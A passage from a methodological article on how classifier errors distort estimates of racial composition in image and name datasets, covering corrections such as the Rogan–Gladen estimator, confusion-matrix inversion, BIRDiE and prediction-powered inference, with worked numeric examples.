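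| | True Latino share | Latinos labelled Latino | Others labelled Latino | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News archive | 5% | 3.25% | 3.8% | 7.05% |
| Travel site | 20% | 13% | 3.2% | 16.2% |

The measured Latino share is too high for the news archive and too low for the travel site. When a group is rare, the classifier has more chances to add people to it wrongly than to miss its members. More than half of the faces labelled Latino in the news archive are of people from other groups. The two kinds of error cancel only when the true share is about 10.3%. At any other true share, they move the measured share towards that figure.

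Measured differences between collections also shrink. Each extra percentage point of Latinos in a collection adds 0.65 points of correctly labelled Latinos and removes 0.04 points of false positives, so the measured gap between two collections is 61% of the true gap. The 15-point gap between the travel site and the news archive is measured as 9.15 points. The travel site's Latino share is four times the news archive's but appears to be 2.3 times as large.

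A highly accurate classifier can still mismeasure a collection's composition. This classifier labels 94% of the faces in the news archive correctly but overstates the Latino share by two-fifths. In *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Hopkins and King (2010) warned political scientists about the same problem with text classifiers.

Researchers seldom correct for misclassification. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers. About 90% reported proportions or similar statistics, but only one used an error correction method. The correction methods the paper proposes are for regressions, which the same errors also distort. According to Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, the usual diversity metrics and statistical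 tests for face datasets also do not account for the classifier's accuracy.

### Working back to the true share

Solving the formula for the true share gives

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the travel site this is (16.2 − 4) / (65 − 4) = 20%, and for the news archive (7.05 − 4) / 61 = 5%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after two researchers who published it for screening tests in 1978, and computer scientists call it "adjusted classify and count". *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death* (King and Lu, 2008) traces it to a 1970 paper.

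The correction removes bias but adds noise, because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the auditor checks 1,000 random faces from the travel site, about 200 will be Latino, and the margin of error on the sensitivity will be almost 7 percentage points. The corrected share then has a margin of about ±2.8 points, even if the classifier has labelled millions of faces. Counting the Latinos among the 1,000 reference labels, without using the classifier, would give a margin of ±2.5 points. So there is little reason to use the correction when the auditor already has a random labelled sample from the collection, and it is useful mainly for collections that nobody has checked by hand.

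Resampling can carry this uncertainty into the final result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated judge to estimate what share of 65,704 pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The researchers estimated the judge's sensitivity from only 70 pairs and its false positive rate from 94, so they repeated the correction 10,000 times. Each time, they resampled the reviewed papers and drew new values for both rates. They took their confidence intervals from the spread of the results.

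The formula can also give impossible answers. If the classifier labels 3% of a collection Latino, the corrected share is (3 − 4) / 61, or −1.6%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the measured share is below the false positive rate. A negative result may be due to chance in a small sample, but it may also mean that the false positive rate in this collection is actually below 4%. If an auditor replaces the negative number with zero without reporting it, readers lose a sign that the assumed rate may be wrong.

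No correction can help if the classifier never uses a label, as FairFace never labels anyone Native American. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the same problem with an automated judge that was supposed to flag faults in AI agents' conversations but flagged none in one batch.

A second problem in the same study was that it measured sensitivity per type of fault but counted faults per turn of conversation, so it reported its corrected figures only as rough orders of magnitude. Auditors of faces could easily make the same mistake. Lee and Velez's figure of 9% for Latino officials, for example, rests on several pictures of each person, so it is unsuitable for correcting a count of single faces.

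### Error rates that change between collections

If the false positive rate on the travel site is 8% instead of 4%, the measured share rises to 0.65 × 20 + 0.08 × 80 = 19.4%, close to the true 20%. An auditor who corrects it with the 4% rate from the news archive gets (19.4 − 4) / 61 = 25.2%, which increases the error from 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

A different mix of non-Latinos is enough to double the false positive rate. Suppose the classifier labels 20% of Middle Eastern people Latino, but only 2% of everyone else who isn't Latino. If one in nine non-Latinos in the news archive is Middle Eastern, the average false positive rate there is 4%. If one in three on the travel site is Middle Eastern, the average is 8%. King and Lu found this flaw in verbal autopsy, which estimates causes of death from the symptoms that relatives describe. Researchers measured error rates in hospitals and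 applied them to villages. But a false positive rate for malaria is an average over all the other causes of death, and their mix differs between hospital and village. King and Lu say it would take a "miraculous mathematical coincidence" for the rate to stay the same.

Sensitivity can change even more. FairFace's sensitivity for Southeast Asians was 15% on news photographs and 51% on protest pictures. If 10% of the people in the protest pictures were Southeast Asian and the false positive rate were 1%, the measured share would be 6%. Correcting that with the sensitivity from the news photographs would give (6 − 1) / (15 − 1), or about 36%, which is much further from the true 10% than the uncorrected 6%.

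In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) tested how well such corrections work under different kinds of change. They used star-rated reviews from two categories and estimated the share of positive ones. The corrections mostly worked well when that share changed but the kinds of positive and negative reviews stayed the same. When the number of positive reviews changed in only one category, most of the corrected estimates got worse, while simple counting got better because its errors partly cancelled out. González and colleagues add that there is no general way to identify which kind of change has taken place.

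Racial groups contain subgroups, as the positive reviews did. If one collection has a larger Black share than another because it shows more Ethiopians, a sensitivity measured mostly on faces of West African descent may well be wrong for that collection.

An auditor with borrowed error rates should at least try a range of them. If the sensitivity could be anywhere from 55 to 75% and the false positive rate from 2 to 8%, a measured share of 16.2% is consistent with a true share between 12 and 27%. A second classifier provides another check. The two classifiers' results, each corrected with that classifier's own error rates, should be about the same. If they differ by more than chance would explain, at least one set of rates doesn't fit the collection.

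### Correcting all groups together

The auditor can avoid the problem with the Middle Eastern faces by keeping them separate instead of averaging over all non-Latinos. Each column of this invented table shows how the classifier labels the members of one group.

| | True Latino | True Middle Eastern | True other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Latino | 65% | 20% | 2% |
| Labelled Middle Eastern | 10% | 50% | 3% |
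| Labelled other | 25% | 30% | 95% |

Call this matrix C, the list of true shares t and the list of measured shares m. Each measured share is a sum over the true groups, so

m = C t, and therefore t = C⁻¹ m

On the travel site, the classifier labels 19.4% of people Latino, 16.9% Middle Eastern and 63.7% other. Solving the three equations gives the true shares, which are 20% Latino, 26.7% Middle Eastern and 53.3% other. The same matrix gives the right answer for the news archive, because the changed mix of non-Latinos no longer affects the matrix's entries.

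Using the matrix to correct all the groups' shares at once always gives shares that add up to 100%, because each column of the matrix does. Shares corrected separately add up to 100% only by chance. Individual shares from the matrix can still be negative, so King and Lu restrict every share to between 0 and 1 and choose the set that best fits the measurements.

The matrix method requires that each group receives each label at the same rate in the validation sample and in the target collection, but the composition of the two may differ. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of pneumonia, which becomes more common in an epidemic but looks the same on an X-ray. They prove that under this assumption the estimates approach the true values as the samples grow, even if the classifier is inaccurate or biased. The validation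 sample must include every group that occurs in the target, and the matrix must be invertible.

For faces, this means that photos of Latinos on the travel site have to resemble those in the news archive in whatever affects the classifier, such as lighting, pose and picture quality. "Other" also includes White, Black and Asian people. If the classifier mislabels these groups at different rates, the error rate for "Other" depends on their mix, so a rate measured in one collection may not apply to another. A matrix that separates the groups helps, but each additional group needs enough validation faces of its own.

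King and Lu's tests are mildly encouraging. They used combinations of symptoms instead of a classifier's labels, but the equation and its assumption have the same form. With 2,822 hospital deaths from Chinese cities, they estimated the shares of 13 causes in one random half of the data from the other half, and the estimates were close to the actual shares. When they used hospitals in three cities to estimate the shares in three others, the fit was only slightly worse. However, hospitals in large Chinese cities probably resemble one another more than a news archive resembles a travel site.

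### Groups that the classifier confuses

Some of the vision-language models that Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested labeled most Southeast Asian faces "East Asian". Suppose a model applies that label to 75% of Southeast Asian faces and 85% of East Asian faces, and a collection contains only these two groups. If the model labels 80% of the collection "East Asian", the corrected East Asian share is (80 − 75) / (85 − 75), or 50%. If it labels 81% that way, the corrected share is 60%. An error of one percentage point in the measured share therefore becomes an error of ten points in the corrected share.

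In matrix terms, the columns for the two groups are nearly the same, so the matrix is close to singular, meaning close to having no inverse. Lipton and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error that depends on the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which reflects how well the classifier separates the groups. If that eigenvalue is halved, the auditor needs about four times as many faces for the same guarantee. If the classifier can't distinguish two groups at all, the eigenvalue is zero and the method fails.

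Near-singularity can add bias as well as noise. In *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Jerzak, King and Strezhnev prove that categories of text that are hard to tell apart can increase the bias of an earlier estimator. They also note that if the texts contain almost no information about the categories, that estimator returns the composition of the labelled set. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a more stable version of the matrix correction that deliberately moves results toward the validation sample's composition by penalising differences from it. With such a method, a plausible-looking Southeast Asian share may reflect whom the auditor put in the validation sample more than who is in the collection.

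It is usually better to merge the two groups and report one Asian share. The model above is useless for separating East from Southeast Asians, but it may still be quite good at distinguishing both groups from everyone else.

### Reweighting by label

Another way to correct the count is to ask what share of the faces with each label really belong to the group. In the news archive, 46% of the faces labelled Latino are Latino, and so are 1.9% of the rest. Multiplying these figures by the measured shares and adding the results gives back the true share:

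0.0705 × 46.1% + 0.9295 × 1.88% ≈ 5%

This approach suits a validation sample stratified by label, for instance one with 500 faces labelled Latino and 500 others, chosen to include enough Latinos. The auditor can read the 46% and the 1.9% directly from such a sample. Estimating the sensitivity requires weighting the sample, because about 96% of the Latinos in it are labelled Latino, compared with 65% in the archive.

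Reweighting is also more precise when the validation sample is a random sample of the target. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that reweighting always has a smaller mean squared error than inverting the matrix in that case. With 1,000 random faces from the travel site, the margin of error would be about ±1.9 points with reweighting and ±2.8 with matrix inversion.

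The 46% depends on the share of Latinos in the collection. On the travel site, with the original error rates, 80% of the faces labelled Latino are Latino. An auditor who applies the news archive's 46% and 1.9% to the travel site estimates a Latino share of 9%. The true share is 20%, so the raw count of 16.2% was closer.

Meertens and colleagues studied this for statistical offices, which may check a classifier once and then use it for years, for example to count solar panels in aerial images. They show that the bias of reweighting grows in proportion to the change in composition and that a larger validation sample does not reduce it. Reweighting can still be better than inversion if the change is small or the classifier is poor, because inversion is then so noisy. But someone comparing two collections usually wants to know how different they are, and reweighting is poorly suited to this because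 it assumes they are alike. They need either a new validation sample for each collection or error rates that they have good reason to think are stable.

### Adding up probabilities

Averaging a classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels has the same weakness as reweighting. Suppose a network's probabilities are perfectly calibrated on the news archive, where it gives Latinos an average probability of 43% for "Latino" and everyone else 3%. The overall average is then 5%, which matches the archive's true share. On the travel site, the average is 0.2 × 43% + 0.8 × 3% = 11%, even further from the true 20% than the count of labels.

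The network's probabilities are right only for a collection with few Latinos. If it gives a face a 0.3 probability of being Latino, the right figure might well be 0.7 in a collection where Latinos are common. González and colleagues note that a classifier generally can't be calibrated for two collections with different compositions. In their experiments, simply averaging the probabilities was a good choice only when the true shares hardly changed.

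The earlier formula also works with the average probabilities in place of the error rates, giving (11 − 3) / (43 − 3) = 20%. Another method adjusts the probabilities themselves. It starts from the average of 11%, raises each face's odds to allow for the higher share of Latinos, takes the new average and repeats until the result stops changing. In the first round, a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.5. Both methods assume that faces from each group look the same in the two collections.

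A network's probabilities can sometimes be used to estimate a group's share when the labels can't. If a network never ranks "Latino" first, its count of Latinos is always zero and can't be corrected. But if it gives "Latino" an average probability of 0.2 for Latinos and 0.05 for everyone else, the average over the collection still varies with the true share. Lipton and colleagues suggest using probabilities when the matrix of labels has no inverse. This doesn't work if the network gives both groups the same probabilities, or if the model returns only a written answer, as many vision-language models do.

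### People without a label

None of this covers people who get no label, which happens when the detector misses them, their face is too small or partly hidden, or the model outputs "unclear" or a refusal.

If 10% of the people in a collection are labelled "Latino" and 40% have no label, the Latino share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, even if every label is correct. It is 10% if none of the unlabelled people are Latino and 50% if all of them are. The width of this range equals the unlabelled share, so collecting more pictures doesn't narrow it. In the LAION-400M audit, more than half the boxes are "unclear", so the range for every group is more than 50 percentage points wide.

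Auditors commonly drop the unlabelled people, which gives a Latino share of 10 / 60, or 16.7%. That is correct only if Latinos are as common among the unlabelled as among the labelled. If they are half as common there, the true share is 13.3%, and if they are twice as common, it is 23.3%. An auditor who can defend those limits may report 13 to 23%, which is more useful than 10 to 50% and, unlike 16.7% alone, reflects the uncertainty about the unlabelled people.

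Size limits and refusals affect some groups more than others, so the racial composition of the unlabelled people often differs from that of the labelled ones. In *VISTA*, Qwen2-VL's refusal rates were 35% for Black people and 51% for Asian people. At those rates, a collection that is half Black and half Asian would appear 57% Black, even if the model never confused the two groups.

Labelling errors move the bounds on each group's share. Suppose the classifier labels 16.7% of the people it classifies as Latino, with a sensitivity of 65% and a false positive rate of 4%. The corrected share is 20.8% of labelled people, or 12.5% of everyone, so the Latino share of the whole collection lies between 12.5% and 52.5%. The error rates have to come from people whom the classifier did label, since they would probably be worse for hidden or blurred faces.

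Whether a missing label is a gap in the data also depends on what the audit measures. Someone photographed from behind, whose race no viewer could guess, has no perceived race in that picture, so an audit of depiction can leave this person out of the denominator as long as the auditors report the exclusion. But leaving out a face that the software rejected for being 28 pixels wide is an error if viewers could easily assign it a race. An audit of who was photographed cannot exclude the person seen from behind, because that person still has a self-identified race.

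Human coders can narrow the bounds by classifying a random sample of the unlabelled people. For those marked "unclear", the auditor can then add "unclear" to the matrix as another label with its own rate for each group. Undetected people are harder to sample, because coders have to search whole pictures for them.

Suppose the coders can judge three-quarters of the unlabelled people in the example and find that a fifth of those are Latino. That adds 6 points to the 10% already labelled Latino and leaves 10% of all people unresolved, so the Latino share lies between 16% and 26%, apart from sampling error. More coding of the same pictures is unlikely to remove this 10-point range, because it comes from people the coders could not classify.

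## When do labelling errors bias comparisons, and what corrects them?

An auditor who cannot accurately estimate the Black share of a collection may still want to know whether it is higher under captions about crime than under other captions. Labelling errors can bias this comparison too. The classifier's error rates often differ between the two groups of images, and even when they are the same, the measured difference is usually smaller than the true one.

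### Random error shrinks differences

Error is random if its rate doesn't depend on any other variable in the analysis, and differential if it does. In a comparison of captions, the error is random if the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same for every caption. Random error shrinks real differences without creating false ones, by an amount that depends on whether race is the outcome or the predictor.

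When an auditor compares the Latino share of images under two captions, race is the outcome variable. If a hypothetical classifier labels 65% of Latinos and 4% of everyone else as Latino, the measured difference between the captions is 61% (65% minus 4%) of the true difference, regardless of the collection's racial composition.

When the auditor instead asks whether Latinos appear with some caption more often than other people do, race is the predictor, and labelling errors mean that both groups being compared contain Latinos and non-Latinos. In the news archive that is 5% Latino, only 46.1% of the faces labelled Latino are Latino, as are 1.9% of the other faces. The measured difference is therefore about 44% (46.1 − 1.9) of the true difference. On the travel site that is 20% Latino, the same calculation gives 72%. A true difference of 10 points in both collections would appear as 4.4 points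 in the archive and 7.2 on the travel site, so an auditor might conclude that the travel site is more biased.

### Differential error can create them

Suppose 10% of the people in a collection are Black, both in images with ordinary captions and in images with crime captions. The classifier correctly labels 85% of them as Black in both groups. It wrongly labels 2% of the other people as Black in images with ordinary captions, but 6% in images with crime captions.

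| | Ordinary captions | Crime captions |
|---|---|---|
| True Black share | 10% | 10% |
| Black people labelled Black | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Other people labelled Black | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Measured Black share | 10.3% | 13.9% |

The audit would report a Black share 35% higher under crime captions, entirely because of classifier error. The higher false positive rate could have several causes. Crime reports often include badly lit mugshots and grainy security camera stills. If the classifier is a vision-language model whose input includes the background, handcuffs or a police car may affect its labels. The crime pictures may also show more people from the groups that the classifier tends to mislabel as Black.

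Differential error can also hide a real difference. If the true Black share under crime captions were 15%, and the classifier identified only 55% of the Black people there with a false positive rate of 2%, the measured share would be just under 10%, about the same as under the other kind of caption.

Overall accuracy reveals little about this bias. The classifier in the table is right about 96.7% of the people under ordinary captions and 93.1% of those under crime captions. If one picture in a hundred has a crime caption, a random validation sample of 1,000 people will contain about ten from crime pictures, with probably at most one false positive among them. The auditor therefore has to sample the crime captions separately. A sample of 400 non-Black people from each kind of caption is just large enough to detect the four-point difference between the false positive rates, with a margin of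 error of about 2.7 points.

Borrowed error rates increase the bias here too. If the auditor applies the rates from ordinary captions to both shares, the corrected figures are 10% and 14.3%, and the false excess grows from 35% to 43%. Using a separate false positive rate for crime captions brings their corrected share back to 10%.

### Errors that follow income

The best evidence that such errors occur in practice comes from predicting race from names, because those predictions can be checked against the self-reported race in some southern states' voter files. In *Misclassification and bias in predictions of individual ethnicity from administrative records*, Argyle and Barber ran BISG, which predicts race from surname and address, on the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina. About 15% of the labels were wrong in each state, and the method failed to label about a third of Black voters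 as Black.

BISG's error rates varied with neighbourhood income. In neighbourhoods with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, it mislabelled nearly half of the Black voters, and in the richest neighbourhoods almost all of them. It mislabelled White voters most often in the poorest neighbourhoods. Black and White Americans share many surnames, such as Brown and Johnson, so for these names BISG relies mainly on the neighbourhood. It therefore labels a Black voter called Johnson on a mostly White street as White. Hispanic voters' surnames are more distinctive, and the error rate for these voters rose much less with income.

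A researcher who used these labels would get a distorted picture of Black voters in North Carolina.

| | Self-reported race | BISG | BISG plus second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income in Black voters' neighbourhoods | $48,435 | $41,193 | $46,435 |
| Black share of campaign donors | 12.3% | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Black turnout in 2016 | 58.6% | 38.7% | 55.5% |
| Black voters living where another group is larger | 57.7% | 32.7% | 50.6% |

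The turnout figure is so low partly because Argyle and Barber followed the usual practice of dividing the number of Black voters by the census count of eligible Black citizens. A Black voter whom BISG labels White is missing from the numerator but still counted in the denominator. This undercounting alone would lower turnout only to about 49%, since BISG's error rates for all registered voters imply that it would label about 83% as many people Black as there really are. The other ten points of the shortfall probably arise because the Black voters it misses are richer and vote more often.

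The last column shows a correction by Argyle and Barber, who fed the BISG probabilities into a second model along with each voter's party, age and sex, neighbourhood data and campaign donation records. They trained the model on Florida voters and tested it in North Carolina. The correction helped a good deal for Black voters but made the income estimate for Asian voters worse. It also relies on race being related to all those variables in the same way in both states.

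### An accurate classifier in a regression

According to TeBlunthuis and colleagues, classification error is guaranteed to weaken a finding only when the error is random and the model is a simple linear regression with one predictor. With several predictors, even random error can push an estimate away from zero. Researchers therefore can't assume, as they sometimes do, that a result found despite classification error must be real. For example, if an auditor compares the captions of city and country pictures while controlling for inferred race, the mislabelled people leave part of the effect of race uncontrolled, and that part will be included in the estimated effect of the setting.

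A test on 448,000 news-site comments, which human readers had rated for toxicity, shows the problem in text. Google's Perspective classifier agreed with the readers on 92% of the comments. But its errors were weakly correlated (0.12) with the subject, because it too often called comments toxic when they mentioned someone's race or ethnicity.

That was enough to change the results of two regressions. In the one that used toxicity as a predictor, the classifier's labels hid a direct relationship between a comment's likes and whether it mentioned identity. In the one that used toxicity as the outcome, the classifier's labels produced a small negative effect of likes, while the human labels showed no detectable effect. With almost half a million comments, or millions of web images in an audit, sampling error is so small that even a slight bias will look like a real effect.

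In one simulation by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, a 74% accurate classifier with differential error reversed the sign of an estimate. They compared four corrections that use a hand-coded sample, and only their own worked in all the situations they tried. It models how the classifier's label depends on the true label and on the other variables in the regression, so it can handle differential error if the researcher specifies that dependence correctly. A correction that used only summary rates from a confusion matrix failed because those rates average over the variable that the errors depend on.

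They also recommend a test that an image auditor could easily copy, which checks whether the caption helps predict the classifier's label once the hand-coded race of the face is known. If it does, the error is differential.

### Language models that decline to answer

A model that labels only some people can bias a comparison even if every label is correct. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel gave three language models and several older tools the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Of these voters, 5,000 each were White, Black and Hispanic, and the rest were Asian or of other races. The language models received only the name and the country.

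Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy of any tool on the voters it labelled, 89.3%, but its lead came from leaving out the hard names. It labelled only 50.5% of voters, refused to label 21%, and answered "Unknown" for 29%. An older neural network called pyethnicity was 90.0% accurate on the voters that both tools labelled, and 94.1% accurate on the half of voters it was most confident about. The same happened with gender. On the few Chinese given names that both Haiku and a standard gender tool labelled, each matched the name's majority gender 85.4% of the time.

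Haiku left 75% of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. Counting its labels would put the Black share of the sample at under 10%, when the true share is 25%.

Pipal and colleagues then used each tool's labels to compare Black and White voters. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters are registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. White voters are on average 4.3 years older than Black voters.

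| Labels used | Measured registration gap | Measured age gap |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| Haiku | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |
| pyethnicity | 27.2 points | 3.8 years |
| Haiku, with pyethnicity where Haiku gave no label | 26.7 points | 4.2 years |
| BISG with county, most likely race | 23.1 points | 1.7 years |
| BISG with county, weighted by probability | 16.2 points | 0.9 years |

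Every tool's labels understated the registration gap, by between 36% and 65%. This is again mostly because the labels mix the groups. Many of the voters labelled White are Black Democrats, so the White group looks more Democratic than it is. Haiku understated the gap least. Qwen 2.5, a small model that runs on a laptop, understated it most, although it labelled almost everyone. Using BISG's probabilities as weights, instead of assigning each voter to a single race, made the estimated gap even smaller.

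The error in the age gap had a different cause. Haiku's labels more than doubled the gap, and 4.4 of the 6 extra years came from leaving out voters it did not label. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were 55 years old on average, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so excluding them lowered the average age of those who remained. Its outright refusals had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names are more common among younger people, which would make older Black voters harder to recognise, but they could not test this.

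Reweighting the labelled voters to the right racial mix would not help, because the selection happens among Black voters. Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity's almost removed the error in the age gap but increased the error in the registration gap, because it added names that are hard to classify, along with the mistakes in their labels. A change that corrects one comparison may therefore not correct another made with the same labels.

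These error sizes apply to one sample in one state, and to small models that newer ones outperform. A larger model may answer "Unknown" less often, but it could still give that answer more often for some kinds of people than for others, and its accuracy on the people it does classify would not reveal this.

### BIRDiE

Surnames can be used to correct these comparisons without self-reported race data. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) call this method Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE) in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*.

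Suppose two surnames are equally common in a town. BISG gives the bearers of one an 80% probability of being Black, and the bearers of the other 20%. In the voter file, 62% of the first group are Democrats and 38% of the second. The usual method weights each voter by these probabilities:

Black rate = 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 38% = 57.2%

White rate = 0.2 × 62% + 0.8 × 38% = 42.8%

That gives a gap of 14.4 points. But the method treats a Black and a White bearer of the same surname as equally likely to be Democrats. BIRDiE makes a different assumption, that Black voters are equally likely to be Democrats whichever surname they have, and likewise White voters. Call the two rates b and w. Then

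0.8b + 0.2w = 62%

0.2b + 0.8w = 38%

and the solution is b = 70% and w = 30%, a gap of 40 points. BIRDiE does this for thousands of surnames at once, and can allow the rates to differ between places.

The same paper gives a formula for the error of the weighting method, where Y is the outcome, R is 1 for members of the group, and the covariance is taken among people with the same surname, address and other known traits:

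error = −(average covariance of Y and R) / (group's share)

In the town, the covariance among bearers of either surname is 0.8 × 0.2 × (70% − 30%) = 6.4%. Half the voters are Black, so the estimate for Black voters is 6.4% / 0.5 = 12.8 points too low, at 57.2% instead of 70%. If the outcome differs by race in the same direction among neighbours with the same surname, weighting will always understate the gap, however well calibrated the probabilities are.

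In the full North Carolina voter file, the true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 points. The weighting method estimated it at 24.1 and BIRDiE at 48.5. In the sample drawn by Pipal and colleagues, where the gap was 52.9, BIRDiE's main estimate was 54.1, but versions that estimated separate rates for each county from surnames alone underestimated the gap by 9 to 12 points. Adding the language models' answers to BISG made the individual labels more accurate but did not improve BIRDiE's estimates. The models use the same surnames as BISG, so combining them counts that evidence twice and produces overconfident probabilities.

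BIRDiE's assumption fails when the surname itself affects the outcome, for instance when employers reject applicants because of their names. It also fails when a racial category is too broad. The census counts people named Gupta and Kim as Asian, but Indian and Korean Americans differ in income and in where they live, so the surname still predicts the outcome within the category. McCartan and colleagues extend BIRDiE using data on the names of such subgroups. If addresses rather than names cause the problem, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests predicting race from the surname alone, which gives less precise results.

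### From names to faces

Much of this applies to face classifiers. BISG relies more on the neighbourhood when a surname is ambiguous, and a vision-language model given a loosely cropped face may well rely more on the background when the face is ambiguous. If so, it will tend to mislabel Black people as White in settings where its training pictures mostly showed White people, such as operating theatres, and the audit will overstate the share of surgeons who are White. Lee and Velez's comparison of cities was biased in the same way, because BISG used each city's population to estimate the race of its officials.

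Missing labels can also bias comparisons. If a model answers "unclear" more often for faces in dark pictures, and pictures with crime captions are darker, the faces it labels in those pictures are an unrepresentative sample. Auditors should compare models on the same faces, and check whether the share of missing labels varies with the caption as well as with race.

BIRDiE is much harder to transfer to faces. It would have to assume that, among people of the same race, the classifier's score is independent of the caption. But the score also depends on skin tone, lighting and picture quality, so the assumption fails if newspapers illustrate crime stories with darker-skinned Black people or with worse photographs. A voter's surname is fixed long before they register with a party, whereas the photograph that determines the score comes from the same editorial decision as the caption. BISG also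 gets its probabilities from a census, and no census records how often FairFace gives each score to people of each race.

Researchers with a list of names usually can't find out anyone's race, but an image auditor can ask people to judge it from the pictures.

### Correcting with a random hand-coded sample

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It uses the classifier's labels for the whole collection and a random hand-coded sample to estimate how wrong they are on average. For a group's share, the estimator, which *PERRY* (2025) sets out in general form, is

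share = average of f over all N people + average of (Y − f) over the n hand-coded people

where f is 1 if the classifier puts a person in the group and Y is 1 if the coders do. If the classifier labels 7.05% of a collection Latino, and in the sample its count exceeds the coders' by 2.05 percentage points, the corrected share is 5%.

Because the sample comes from the collection itself, the correction doesn't require knowing the classifier's sensitivity, its false positive rate or why it errs. A bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

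How much precision the classifier adds is another matter. Take a group that makes up 5% of a very large collection, a classifier with a sensitivity of 65% and a false positive rate of 4%, and 1,000 hand-coded people. If the auditor ignores the classifier and just counts the coders' labels, the standard error, which is about half the margin of error, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.69 percentage points

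With the correction, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the differences Y − f in the sample. The classifier misses 1.75% of all people and wrongly adds 3.8%, so it is wrong about 5.55% of them. The standard error is

√((0.0555 − 0.0205²) / 1,000) = 0.74 percentage points

So the auditor would have done better without the classifier, because it makes more errors than the group has members. The number of errors is also harder to estimate than the number of members.

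*PPI++* (2023) acknowledges that the plain method can do worse than hand coding when predictions are inaccurate, and adds a weight λ that determines how far to rely on the classifier:

share = λ × average of f over all people + average of (Y − λf) over the hand-coded people

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction. A weight of 0 leaves only the hand coding, as *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out. For a very large collection, the best weight is the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f, and both can be estimated from the data. In the example this is

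λ = (0.0325 − 0.05 × 0.0705) / (0.0705 × 0.9295) = 0.44

| Method | Standard error | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding alone | 0.69 points | ±1.4 points |
| Plain correction | 0.74 points | ±1.5 points |
| Correction with a weight of 0.44 | 0.59 points | ±1.2 points |

With the best weight, using the classifier improves the estimate as much as hand-coding about 370 more people. That is a modest gain for running a network on millions of faces, and an auditor might prefer to pay for the extra coding. For a group that makes up 20% of the collection, the gain would equal hand-coding about 780 more people, because the classifier's errors would be fewer relative to the group's size.

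*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that in large samples the tuned version is at least as precise as an estimate that ignores the predictions. With only 50 group members in the sample, the estimated weight will be somewhat off, so a very poor classifier could still make the estimate slightly less precise.

### Correcting a comparison

A classifier can be more useful for comparisons if the auditor hand-codes enough people on each side. Suppose that, in the crime-caption example, coders label 1,000 people from each kind of caption and the auditor corrects the two shares separately. This removes the false difference of 3.6 percentage points, apart from chance error. The margin of error on the difference is ±1.7 points with the best weights, compared with ±2.6 with hand coding alone. Without the classifier, coders would have to label about 2,300 people per side for the same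 precision.

A regression with many variables needs something more general. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. The researcher trains a model on the hand-coded cases to predict the coders' label from the classifier's label and the other variables. Call its prediction g. Each person in the collection then gets the value

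Ỹ = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

where R is 1 if coders labelled the person and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability with which the researcher selected that person for coding. The researcher uses Ỹ as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

Individual values can fall far outside the range 0 to 1. If g is 0.3 and one person in a hundred is hand-coded, someone without a hand label gets 0.3. A coded person gets 0.3 + 100 × 0.7 = 70.3 if the coders say "Latino" and 0.3 − 100 × 0.3 = −29.7 if they don't. But R / π averages to 1, so g cancels out on average, leaving only the coders' labels. If g is wrong, the results are less precise but still centred on the right value. The method splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, to keep g from fitting its own training cases too closely.

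Selection probabilities may differ between people, so an auditor can code half of the crime pictures and one in ten thousand of the others. But the auditor has to know every probability, and none can be zero. If the coders skip blurred faces, those faces have no chance of selection and the guarantee no longer holds. The sample also has to include the people whom the classifier left unlabelled. The model can treat "no label" as another answer from the classifier, which removes the kind of selection that doubled Haiku's age gap but doesn't correct for people whom the detector missed.

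In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, a classifier with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Correcting the estimates with design-based supervised learning restored the intended coverage. They also estimated how common various categories were in real sets of texts, using 100 hand-coded texts for each. For misinformation, a language model's labels were 78% accurate, but the share estimated from them was off by 9 percentage points. The typical error was 5.0 points with hand coding alone and 4.3 with the correction. For toxicity, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the typical errors were 5.0 and 4.9 points. For simple shares, most of the benefit came from the 100 hand-coded texts.

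Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, apply the method to pictures, including protest scenes and images from American news reports on migrant caravans. They too find that ignoring small error rates can seriously bias a result.

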